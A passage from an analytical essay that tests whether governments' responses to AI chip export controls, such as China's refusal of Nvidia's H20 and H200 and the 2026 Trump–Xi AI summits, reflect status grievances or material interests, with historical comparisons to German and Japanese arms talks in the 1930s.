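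Restraint also brought Singapore public praise. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the US wanted it "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Helberg also said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. The praise did not remove Singapore from the list or end the licence requirement. Still, a government that wanted either chips or respect could see that politeness was bringing it some respect and might bring it more chips.

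A calm response may be only weak evidence against a status grievance. Suppose a government in Singapore's position would respond calmly 85% of the time if it had a grievance and 95% of the time if it had none. The likelihood ratio is 85/95, or about 0.9, so an observer who began at even odds would still put the chance of a grievance at 47%. Polish anger is only slightly more informative if complaining had almost no downside. If a government that felt insulted would respond angrily 90% of the time, and one that only wanted future chips would do so 70% of the time, an observer who began at even odds would put the chance of insult at 56%.

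Tone is most informative when it goes against a government's incentives. An angry statement from Singapore that November would have put licences at risk, so it would have been much stronger evidence of a grievance than the same words from Warsaw. The closest Singapore came was a complaint from its home affairs ministry that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of the American server supplier Super Micro. This complaint was about reciprocity between two police forces, and Singapore could make it without seeming to tolerate evasion because it was asking for more enforcement.

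## Refusing useful chips after an insult

Poland's protest cost its government almost nothing, which is partly why it is hard to interpret. Refusing useful goods is more expensive. If a state turns down chips it needs because of how another state offered them, their value gives some idea of what it will pay for respect. The reasoning behind this costly-refusal test goes as follows:

1. A chip is useful to a state if buying it at the asking price would leave the state richer or safer.
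2. A government that cared only about wealth and safety would let its companies buy useful chips.
3. Therefore, a government that refuses them wants something else at least as much as the wealth or safety it gives up.
4. If it refuses soon after an insult, and nothing else explains the refusal, what it wants is to avoid accepting the insult.
5. Therefore, the gain it gives up is the least it would pay for respect.

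Suppose chips worth $3 billion to a country are on sale for $2 billion. A government that refuses them because of an insult gives up $1 billion, so avoiding the insult must be worth at least that much to it. In the earlier formula, the loss of rank from accepting (*bS*) must be at least as large as the gain given up (*aM*). This is only a minimum, because the government might also have refused a gain of $5 billion. The estimate applies only to this insult, because *S* has no natural unit for comparing it with others.

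The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because a chip that is useful this year can leave a country more dependent on the seller later. Establishing the fourth premise requires ruling out every other reason for refusing, and the best-known case involved several.

### The H20 from April to August 2025

That case is China's response to the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for the Chinese market. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* covers the American side of the story, and Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* summarises a Financial Times report on the Chinese side. Together they give this sequence:

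- The April 2025 halt to H20 sales left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of chips it could not deliver, and its Chinese customers did not know whether they would ever get them.
- On Monday 14 July, Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had promised to grant licences for the chip.
- On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on the television channel CNBC. Lutnick said the US did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and added: "The fourth one down, we want to keep China using it". The US wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", and to sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".
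- In the weeks that followed, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, told big technology companies to stop ordering H20s until it had finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, told companies not to buy any Nvidia chips at all.
- By 22 August, the Financial Times had reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and had looked for ways to stop the purchases.

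The H20 was useful to Chinese companies. Quartz reports that most of China's advanced AI data centres still relied on Nvidia chips. TechCentral.ie's *China puts restrictions on Nvidia following moves by Trump administration* (2025) reports that companies told regulators their AI work depended on these chips. Some had moved inference, the running of finished models, to Chinese chips but still needed Nvidia's for training.

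The word "addicted" may have made the remarks much more offensive in China. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* connects it to the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the opium trade and took Hong Kong. Chinese leaders could easily have made the same connection, but this is the article's interpretation, not a quotation from a Chinese leader.

### How much rests on unnamed sources

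Lutnick made his remarks on television, but the Chinese reaction is much harder to check. The notices were informal, so there is no published text explaining the regulators' reasons, and the summaries of the Financial Times report do not name anyone who called the remarks insulting. The test depends on whether the remarks led to the notices, and the evidence for that comes from unnamed people speaking to one newspaper.

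The summaries also disagree about how strong the link was. Engadget says regulators discouraged purchases because they found the remarks insulting. Tom's Hardware says the remarks intensified a years-long effort, and that some of the country's senior leaders felt insulted. TechCentral.ie says the remarks gave regulators further justification. If Engadget is right, Nvidia might have sold many more H20s had Lutnick been more tactful. If TechCentral.ie is right, regulators might have sent the same notices anyway and given a different reason.

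People with different aims could have wanted to tell this story. A Chinese official promoting domestic chips might prefer to blame American rudeness for the disruption to companies. Someone hoping to sell more chips to China might want Washington to think the only problem was Lutnick's choice of words. The report could still be true, but the insult may have mattered less than the report suggests.

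### The information in the insult

Lutnick's remarks were disrespectful, but they also gave the Chinese government information about American plans. Even a government with no pride might have stopped buying the chips after hearing them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the H20 would bring China a benefit of 10, and that a sudden halt to sales after Chinese companies had come to depend on it would do 60 in harm. If the government puts the chance of such a halt at 10%, the expected loss is 6 and buying makes sense. If the interview convinces the government that the US is deliberately creating dependence to use later, it might raise its estimate to 20%. The expected loss is then 12, and the government should refuse even if the US makes the offer politely.

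Calling the H20 "fourth best" mostly added disrespect, since everyone in the industry knew it was a weakened chip. "Addicted" was disrespectful too, but it also meant that the cabinet member responsible for export licences had described dependence as the purpose of the sales. A refusal caused by "fourth best" would therefore be much better evidence of a status grievance than one caused by "addicted". The Financial Times' sources reportedly objected to the remarks as a whole, so we can't tell which one caused the refusal.

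Lutnick's promise to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" gave China another material reason to favour its own chips. If the US sells chips slightly better than China's, China can get better American chips by making better Chinese ones. A ministry that wanted only the most powerful hardware could therefore have pushed companies towards Huawei.

To separate the effects of the strategy and the disrespect, an observer would need a case with only one of them. If the plan had leaked in a neutrally worded memo, for example, the Chinese government would have learned about the dependence without being publicly belittled. A crude joke about Chinese engineers would have been an insult with no new information about chip sales.

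### Remote shutdown, domestic chipmakers and bargaining

The CAC's official concern was security. It summoned Nvidia executives over the possibility that someone could shut the chips down remotely, which Nvidia strongly denied. A remote shutdown would be more serious than a halt to sales because it could also disable stockpiled chips. The NDRC's advice to avoid all Nvidia chips also fits a worry about the company's hardware better than one about the H20's place in the product range.

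But the Chinese government did not act as if it were sure of the danger. TechCentral.ie reports that other ministries welcomed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in July. Companies also kept training models on the Nvidia chips they already had. The CAC may have been more worried than the other ministries, or it may have used a real but modest worry to support a policy the government wanted for other reasons.

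Protecting Chinese chipmakers is the most obvious of those reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, the government already required domestic data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from local manufacturers, and state media had called the H20 unsafe and outdated. Every H20 order a company cancelled was a possible sale for Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

But the goal of self-reliance cannot by itself explain why China's policy changed between April and August, because the goal did not change in that time. China had wanted self-reliance for years, yet its companies bought H20s until the US blocked sales in April. This is probably the best argument that the insult mattered, but the April block also showed that the US could cut off even a compliant chip. The block and Lutnick's interview came within about three months of each other, and either could have led China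 to turn an old preference into an order.

Finally, the refusal may have been a bargaining move, since a buyer who rejects the fourth-best product may get an offer of the third-best. Nvidia was already working on a chip for China with about half the computing power of its best product at the time, and Engadget suggested that this was perhaps partly because China had discouraged H20 purchases. Chinese officials were also asking for memory chips that August. If China refused the H20 in the hope of a better offer, what it gave up would not show how much it values respect.

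### Who refused and who paid

The test assumes that whoever refuses the chips also goes without them. In China, regulators made the decision to refuse, but companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba lost the chips. According to Engadget, the companies had little choice because the Cyberspace Administration of China could heavily fine any that ignored it.

If the refusal cost technology companies such as ByteDance $1 billion but brought Chinese chipmakers $900 million in extra profits, a government that counted both equally would be giving up only $100 million. An observer who looked only at the technology companies' losses would overestimate that cost by a factor of ten. If the government expected domestic chips to be worth still more in the long run, it might have thought it was giving up nothing.

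The companies had heard the same remarks and still wanted the chips. This is not strong evidence against a status grievance, because a company's managers answer for its results and not for China's rank. But it means the refusal is evidence only about the government's motives. The Chinese state also stood to lose from the refusal, since slower AI development could hurt the economy and the armed forces, but nobody has published an estimate of that loss that could serve as the price in the test.

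### China's response to the H200

The US later offered a better chip without insulting anyone. If the insult was the main reason for refusing the H20, resistance should then have weakened. If the main reason was self-reliance, resistance should have continued for as long as the government thought American chips would slow the growth of its own industry.

The better offer came in December 2025, when Trump cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers. The H200 had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Accounts of the offer mention no remark like Lutnick's. The US approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

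For about seven months, the Chinese government let almost none of the chips in. Every purchase needed the NDRC's approval (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). In May 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that H200 sales to China had not yet brought in any revenue and that the company did not know whether China would allow imports. State media presented the chips as something China could do without. In March, Global Times quoted an analyst in a headline as saying Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

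The policy eased in July. The government told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips, but they had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). Analysts described this as a way to temporarily ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the total was likely to be under 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested. Officials also wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

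Deliveries then began slowly. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those to stay outside the mainland. They directed buyers to Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. If all ten approved companies were licensed for the maximum, the US was willing to sell a million chips, at least five times what the Chinese government was considering.

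By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the $25,000 per chip that CSIS estimated for the older H100, they would have been worth about $15 billion. Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about 750,000 yuan per chip, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some of the increase was due to growing demand for AI everywhere rather than the Chinese restrictions, but the companies clearly had not lost interest.

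Nvidia itself stopped the sales shortly afterwards. On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, though some may have gone only as far as Hong Kong. Kress gave no reason for stopping. Nvidia's sales to China were under heightened scrutiny, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported, and the chair of its board said that national security was changing its market. The Chinese foreign ministry only referred reporters to its earlier statements, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026).

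China's failure to buy more H200s between then and December 2026 is therefore not evidence of a refusal. The useful period runs from December 2025 to mid-November 2026, and even in that period an observer has to check that the US did not cause the delays. The US did impose conditions, and a Chinese analyst quoted in a Global Times headline in April blamed uncertainty about American policy as well as security concerns. But Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The chips in Hong Kong were waiting for Chinese approval.

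Unnamed sources also supplied much of this account, including the size of the stockpile and the conditions buyers had to meet. However, Kessler's testimony and Kress's statements are public, and both match the leaked reports that sales were close to zero until the summer and limited after it. No public statement supports the claim about insulted leaders in the same way.

### Insult or self-reliance

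The table compares the main events with what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Event | Insult | Domestic chip industry | Fear of remote shutdown | Bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators block a much better chip for seven months | Unexpected, unless the new offer also seemed demeaning | Expected | Expected | Unexpected, unless they were holding out for a still better chip |
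| They relent when companies run short of computing power | Unexpected | Expected | Possible, if the shortage outweighed the risk | Possible |
| Buyers must explain why a Chinese chip will not do | Unexpected | Expected | Possible | Unexpected |
| Most of the licensed chips must stay off the mainland | Unexpected | Possible | Expected | Possible |

As a condition of buying the chips, the Chinese government asked companies whether they could manage with Chinese ones. This condition is the most informative evidence, because the government would need to know the answer if it wanted to protect its chipmakers without holding back its AI developers. A government that had refused chips because of an insult would probably have asked for better treatment before relenting. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise also thinks the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep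 relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

One reported event does not fit this explanation. In October, Reuters said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. A government should have objected if it was determined to keep the market for Huawei, insulted by an offer of the fourth-best chip, or afraid of a hidden switch in Nvidia's hardware. But companies placed these orders, and regulators could still have held the cards at the border, as they did the H200s.

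A continuing grievance over the insult could explain why Chinese leaders were reluctant to accept the H200, but not why they relented in July 2026, when the US was still withholding its best chips and Chinese companies were short of computing power. They may have seen the H200 as another leftover, because Nvidia had since released better chips that the US still refused to sell to China. The US also took a 25% tariff on each H200 as it passed through the country on its way to Chinese buyers, and Lutnick's remarks still stood.

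Suppose the events from December 2025 to November 2026 had a 60% chance of happening if the main motive was to protect the chip industry, 20% if it was fear of remote shutdown, and 10% each if it was insult or bargaining. An observer who initially thought the four motives equally likely would then assign them those same probabilities. One who had read the Financial Times report and started at 70% for insult and 10% for each of the others would end up at about 44% for insult and 38% for protecting the chip industry. The H200 evidence favours the chip-industry motive, but a reader who already trusted the report about the H20 would not have to abandon that report.

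The motives may also have differed between 2025 and 2026, or two of them may have combined. Lutnick's remarks may have made the August 2025 notices earlier or harsher than they would otherwise have been. But if the wish for a domestic chip industry was enough on its own to make regulators refuse, we can't infer from the value of the chips how much the Chinese government would give up for respect.

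If Lutnick had withdrawn his remarks in August 2025 while the H20, its price and the licence terms stayed the same, the regulators' response would have been a much better test. Had they then lifted their notices, it would have been hard to attribute the notices to Huawei's interests or the fear of a remote shutdown, since withdrawing the remarks would have changed neither.

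## Offers of equal rank that bring no material gain

An apology from Lutnick would have changed how the US treated China without changing what China could buy. Governments sometimes make offers like that deliberately. One kind is a face-saving concession, in which a government rewrites a limit without loosening it. The US could, for instance, move China out of the group of arms-embargoed countries it shares with North Korea and into a category of its own, with the same licence requirements and refusals. Another kind is an equal-status offer, in which the US would leave the limit and its wording unchanged but recognise China as an equal somewhere else, perhaps by sharing the chair at AI talks.

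A government might respond to one and not the other. If Polish officials minded the words "tier 2", a seat at the head table of an AI summit might not have helped. But the inference from both kinds of offer is the same:

1. The offer improves a state's rank or treatment and leaves its wealth and safety as they were.
2. A government that objects only for material reasons has still lost as much as before, so it will object as strongly.
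3. A government with a status grievance has now lost less, so it will object less.
4. Therefore, opposition that falls points to status, and opposition that stays the same points to material interest.

The first premise, that the offer raises the government's rank in its own eyes, is the hard one to satisfy. The government has to believe the offer, and the offer has to give it the recognition it wants. Otherwise, its continued opposition will seem to come from material interest when it comes from status grievance. The offer also must not hint at later material gains, because a government might soften in the hope of getting chips or weapons, and that would look like satisfaction with its new rank.

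How much an observer can learn from an offer depends heavily on whether the government believes it and wants that kind of recognition. Suppose a government with a status grievance softens 80% of the time when both conditions hold and never otherwise, while a government with only material motives softens 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. If both conditions hold, the government with a status grievance has a 20% chance of continuing to object, and the one with material motives has a 95% chance. Continued opposition then favours material interest as the explanation by almost 5 to 1.

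But if the offer has only a one-in-four chance of meeting both conditions, the status-minded government will keep objecting 80% of the time. Continued opposition then favours material interest only slightly, by 95 to 80, while a softer position still favours status by 20 to 5. If the offer also implied later gains, though, the materially minded government might soften 20% of the time too, and the observer could learn nothing from a softer position.

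### Germany and equality of rights, 1932–33

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The treaty presented these limits as the start of a general reduction in arms, but Germany's neighbours kept much larger forces. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, German delegates demanded *Gleichberechtigung*, or equality of rights, meaning that any rules the conference agreed should apply equally to Germany and its neighbours. In July, Germany announced that it would stay away until the other powers accepted this principle.

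On 11 December 1932, Britain, France and Italy declared that the conference should be guided by the principle of granting Germany "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". Germany agreed to come back, although it had not gained a single soldier or tank and the Versailles limits were still in force. If we apply the test mechanically, we would conclude that the German objection was at least partly about status, because opposition fell after an offer of recognition alone.

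Equality of rights had obvious military implications. Germany had about 65 million people to France's 42 million, and more heavy industry. Under identical rules it could in time have built the stronger army, as both governments understood. The French wanted the words about security because they intended to get guarantees before Germany got any new weapons. The Germans could read the same sentence to mean that the principle was settled and only the timetable remained. So even a German government that cared only about military strength would have had good reason to accept the declaration, because it could later use the principle to demand the arms.

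A government also gives up little by returning to a conference. If 80% of governments motivated by status and 70% of those motivated by material interests would have gone back to Geneva after such a declaration, their return favours the status explanation by only 8 to 7.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, seven weeks after the declaration. In March, British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald proposed that Germany and France each have an army of 200,000 in Europe, with extra French troops for the colonies, and in May Hitler accepted the plan as a basis for talks. The plan was to run for five years, but by October Britain and France wanted to extend it to eight, in two stages. For the first four years, inspectors would watch Germany, which would still not have the forbidden weapons. The heavily armed states would begin to disarm only after that. When British foreign secretary John Simon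 presented the revised plan on 14 October, Germany left the conference and announced that it was also leaving the League of Nations.

The German government said it was leaving because the other powers had gone back on their offer of equality. The October scheme gives that claim some support, since it put one great power on probation and let the others supervise it. If the grievance was about status, the December offer worked, and opposition returned when the other powers withdrew the recognition it had given.

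Historians of German military planning mostly give a different account. Edward Bennett, in *German Rearmament and the West, 1932–1933* (1979), traces plans for a larger army to before Hitler took office. The defence ministry approved one in November 1932, a month before the declaration, and needed a way around the Versailles limits to carry it out. On this account, equality of rights was largely the legal argument for rearming. Gerhard Weinberg, in *The Foreign Policy of Hitler's Germany* (1970), sees Hitler as unwilling to accept any agreement that would effectively restrict German arms, so a more tactful timetable in October would only have delayed Germany's exit. A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), put much more weight on continuity and thought Hitler wanted what earlier German governments had wanted, to be free of the treaty's restrictions. That freedom would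 have raised both Germany's rank and its strength, so Taylor's reading doesn't favour either motive.

Later German behaviour gives some support to the material reading. In June 1935, Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. This was far below the 60% that had galled Japanese officers, and a government that could not bear formal inequality should have refused it. But the agreement let Germany build many more ships than the Treaty of Versailles did. Britain was also ignoring the treaty and negotiating with Germany as a free party, so the agreement offered Germany status as well as ships.

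The change of government is a separate problem for the test, which works only if the offer changes *S* in the formula *aM* + *bS* while the weights *a* and *b* stay the same. Those weights may also have changed when Hitler replaced Kurt von Schleicher as chancellor, so an observer can't attribute the different answers in December 1932 and October 1933 to the offers alone.

For years before 1932, the German army had also been evading the treaty in secret, partly by training tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union. Secret training brings military strength but no recognition, because other states don't know about it. The German government pursued secret training and public equality at the same time, so it probably valued both to some degree. The December declaration shows that refusing to talk became hard to justify once Germany had the words it had asked for, but it is poor evidence of how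 much of the demand was about rank.

### Japan and the common upper limit, 1934–36

The British idea in the naval talks with Japan was closer to a pure equal-status offer, because Britain intended the fleets to stay unequal. The Washington treaty still limited Japan's battleship tonnage to 60% of the American or British total. That treaty and a later one on smaller warships would expire at the end of 1936 if any party wanted them to. In London in autumn 1934, Ambassador Matsudaira and Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku asked for a *common upper limit* instead of a ratio, so that all three navies would have the same maximum tonnage and each country could decide how much of it to use. Japan also proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the ships best suited to attacking across an ocean, including battleships and aircraft carriers.

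That November, Simon explored a compromise in which the other powers would recognise Japan's equality in principle, and each country would then voluntarily declare what it planned to build over the next few years. The declared programmes would keep the fleets in roughly their existing proportions. American delegates disliked the idea, partly because they expected equality in principle to lead to equality in ships.

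The Japanese government did not take up the idea, and on 29 December 1934 it gave formal notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. The full conference opened in London a year later. Japan again asked for a common upper limit, the others again refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936.

So Japan could perhaps have had equality in name without a larger fleet, but it held out for a common upper limit that would have allowed it as many ships as the US. On the face of it, this points to material interest, because the limit had great military value. With equal fleets, the US would have had a ratio of 1.0 even if it had sent every ship across the Pacific, and 0.8 if it had kept a fifth of them in the Atlantic. Both are far below the 1.5 that Japanese planners thought an attacker needed. An American fleet that weak could not have threatened Japan and would have had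 great difficulty relieving the Philippines.

At the London conference of 1930, Japan got the same submarine limit as the US and Britain, 52,700 tons each. It had asked for about 78,000 tons, and its naval staff was angry about the missing 25,000 tons even though the limit was equal. This is about as clear as the historical evidence gets, but it applies only to the naval staff and to a type of ship that brought much less prestige than battleships.

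Several things weaken the case that Japan refused the 1934 offer for material reasons. The equality Simon had in mind might not have been the recognition Japan wanted. Naval yearbooks would still have shown roughly five American battleships for every three Japanese ones, and a Japanese politician would have had to explain to voters why an equal country had declared that it would build less. The offer was also tentative and the US opposed it, so the Japanese government could reasonably have doubted that it would receive even the recognition.

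The timing is another difficulty, because the Japanese cabinet had decided in September 1934 to end the treaty, before the main talks started. Once a government has made up its mind, its response to an offer depends on how hard the decision is to reverse, as well as on what it originally wanted.

The exit was also dangerous for Japan, because without the treaties the US could build as many ships as Congress would pay for. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. Japanese naval officers did not expect that outcome. In late 1934 they began designing the *Yamato* class, battleships of about 64,000 tons, which the treaty limit of 35,000 tons ruled out. They hoped that a few ships this powerful would make up for smaller numbers. They misjudged the military result, but they still had a material motive for leaving, so Japan was not necessarily giving up the treaties' protection out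 of pride.

Historians disagree about how to weigh these facts. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) emphasizes the navy's strategic ambitions. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) gives more space to the struggle inside the navy between officers who supported the treaties and a "fleet faction" that had resented the ratio since 1921. Admiral Kato Kanji, a leader of that faction, saw the ratio as both an insult and a danger, and even he probably could not have said how much each contributed to his objection.

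In *Race, Status, and Japanese Revisionism in the Early 1930s* (2013), Steven Ward thinks that many Japanese had concluded that Western countries would never accept them as equals because of their race, and that this made it hard for moderates at home to defend cooperation. The Depression, in Oh's view, did more to discredit the moderates than any insult.

These accounts differ about whether an earlier British offer would have worked. If Ward is right, the people who might have welcomed a promise of equality were losing power by 1934, and the same promise could have helped in, say, 1925. Pelz's account implies that no such promise would have satisfied the navy in any year unless ships came with it. The anger over submarines in 1930 fits Pelz better, but the government overruled the naval staff and ratified that year's treaty, so the staff did not yet decide Japan's policy. The refusal of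 1934 is some evidence of material interest, but it would be stronger evidence if Britain and the US had jointly made a firm offer to a cabinet that was still undecided.

### The "G2" label

Donald Trump announced a meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025 by posting that the "G2" would convene shortly. Economists had used the term since the 2000s for the idea that the US and China should lead the world economy together. An American president's use of it gave China a high form of recognition by placing it beside the US and above every other country, but it did not loosen any chip controls.

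But the same meeting also brought material gains. The US halved its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% and suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its newest controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. If Chinese officials sounded friendlier that November, the tariff cut explains the change at least as well as a label of equal rank does.

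It is also doubtful that China wanted this recognition. The Chinese government has long said it wants a world with several centres of power, and Premier Wen Jiabao rejected a G2 in 2009. In 2025 the foreign ministry again responded by supporting a multipolar world. A Chinese leader may like being treated as America's only equal but not want to say so in front of Brazil or Indonesia. China had its standing with such countries to protect, and according to Asia Times (2026) it had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, by the time of a July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

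Turning down the label is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese government doesn't care about rank. It may have been choosing between status conferred by Washington and status conferred by poorer countries that dislike great-power clubs.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first meeting they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun describing the countries as "two leading AI powers".

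On 20 September, just before the second summit, the US proposed a system for it and China to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were kept out of those talks. That should have made the talks a better test of status grievance, because the US was offering China a partner's role in managing the technology but no hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). His wording ranked China above every country except the US, whereas Guo's phrase in May had not specified which of the two came first.

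By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In its account of the agreement, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But China's separate account used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and described the channel as one for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

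If voluntarily adopting another leader's vocabulary is a form of deference, the Chinese government deferred to Trump at most in the meeting, and not in writing. It may have avoided his term to protect its standing, or its officials may simply have kept the ordinary word for AI. Either way, the agreed term gave China no recognition, and if it pleased anyone, it pleased Trump.

A more telling difference is that the Chinese version adds the word "respect". In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) shows that the Chinese release in September said "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials evidently thought the word was worth adding, but adding it required no concession, so it can't show what China would give up for it.

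Trump said that he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not be allowed to launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

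For each summit, the table shows American chip policy at the time and the next Chinese comment on controls or lists among those described in the earlier sections. For Shenzhen, the comment is instead one from 3 December.

| Summit | Recognition for China | US chip controls | Chinese comment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Agreement to talk about AI, government to government | Guidance of 31 May restates licence rule for Chinese-owned companies abroad | "Discriminatory measures" (4 June) |
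| Washington, September | State visit, regular AI dialogue, incident channel | Outside the AI talks | "Discriminatory lists" (12 November) |
| Shenzhen, November | Joint interest in "minimum guardrails", pledge on military AI | Rule on remote access takes effect on the day of the meeting | Position is "consistent" (3 December) |

### Whether the objections changed

Chinese objections to the controls did not noticeably weaken. The last comment in the table is Mao Ning's reply to a question about a closed US congressional hearing on Nvidia. Mao did not know the details but said that China's position on American chip controls had always been the same, according to *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026), on the Beijing newspaper site 新京报网. If China had mainly wanted recognition, we would expect three summits in seven months to have changed how its spokespeople talked about chips, at least slightly.

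But the material loss was growing at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that China's material loss was 4 in April and its loss of rank was 3, for a total objection of 7. If the summits cut the loss of rank to 1 while new rules raised the material loss to 6, the total would still be 7. An observer who saw an unchanged level of complaint would conclude that recognition had no effect, even though it had removed two-thirds of the grievance over rank.

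The best period to examine is between the September summit and the rule of 16 November, because the US did not announce a comparable tightening of chip controls then. The complaint about "discriminatory lists" dates from the end of that period, seven weeks after Trump had given Xi a state visit. This is modest evidence that recognition at summits doesn't remove the objection to lists. We would also expect this if China's grievance is about the lists themselves, in which case ceremony would not be enough and the US would need to make a face-saving concession on the lists.

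China became formally more willing to discuss restraint during 2026. In January it had no AI dialogue with the Trump administration, and by the end of November it had one, with an incident channel and a pledge on military AI. But the Chinese government had favoured such talks before it received this recognition. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though nobody in Washington was talking about a G2 and the US was about to tighten its chip controls again.

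In 2026 the US government was arguably more reluctant than China's. At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump said on the day of the talks that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The new agreements may therefore show that the US became more willing to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that American officials were holding these talks even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

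China didn't give up much in these agreements, either. A promise to report incidents doesn't stop a Chinese company from training any model, and nobody has defined what counts as an incident. Proposing a binding cap on the size of training runs would have tested whether recognition makes China more willing to accept restraint, but no one is known to have done so at these meetings.

China's warmth also has a material explanation. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of "strategic stability" in May as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said after the Shenzhen summit that China had gained "strategic space", including some easing of the technology embargo. If Chinese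 officials expected friendly summits to bring such gains, the offers implied later gains, and even a softer line on chips would not have been clear evidence of a status motive.

They may also have doubted that the recognition was sincere. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the US had asked for AI talks because it feared falling behind, and that they expected more controls anyway. Someone who believes this will not feel honoured by an invitation. They may enjoy being feared, but the US did not mean to offer that kind of recognition.

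### Was the November rule itself a slight?

A defender of the status explanation can reasonably reply that the US never made an equal-status offer in November, because its new rule cancelled whatever recognition the summit brought. The US filed the rule three days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day they met. On this view, China's bad reaction does not show that it is indifferent to status.

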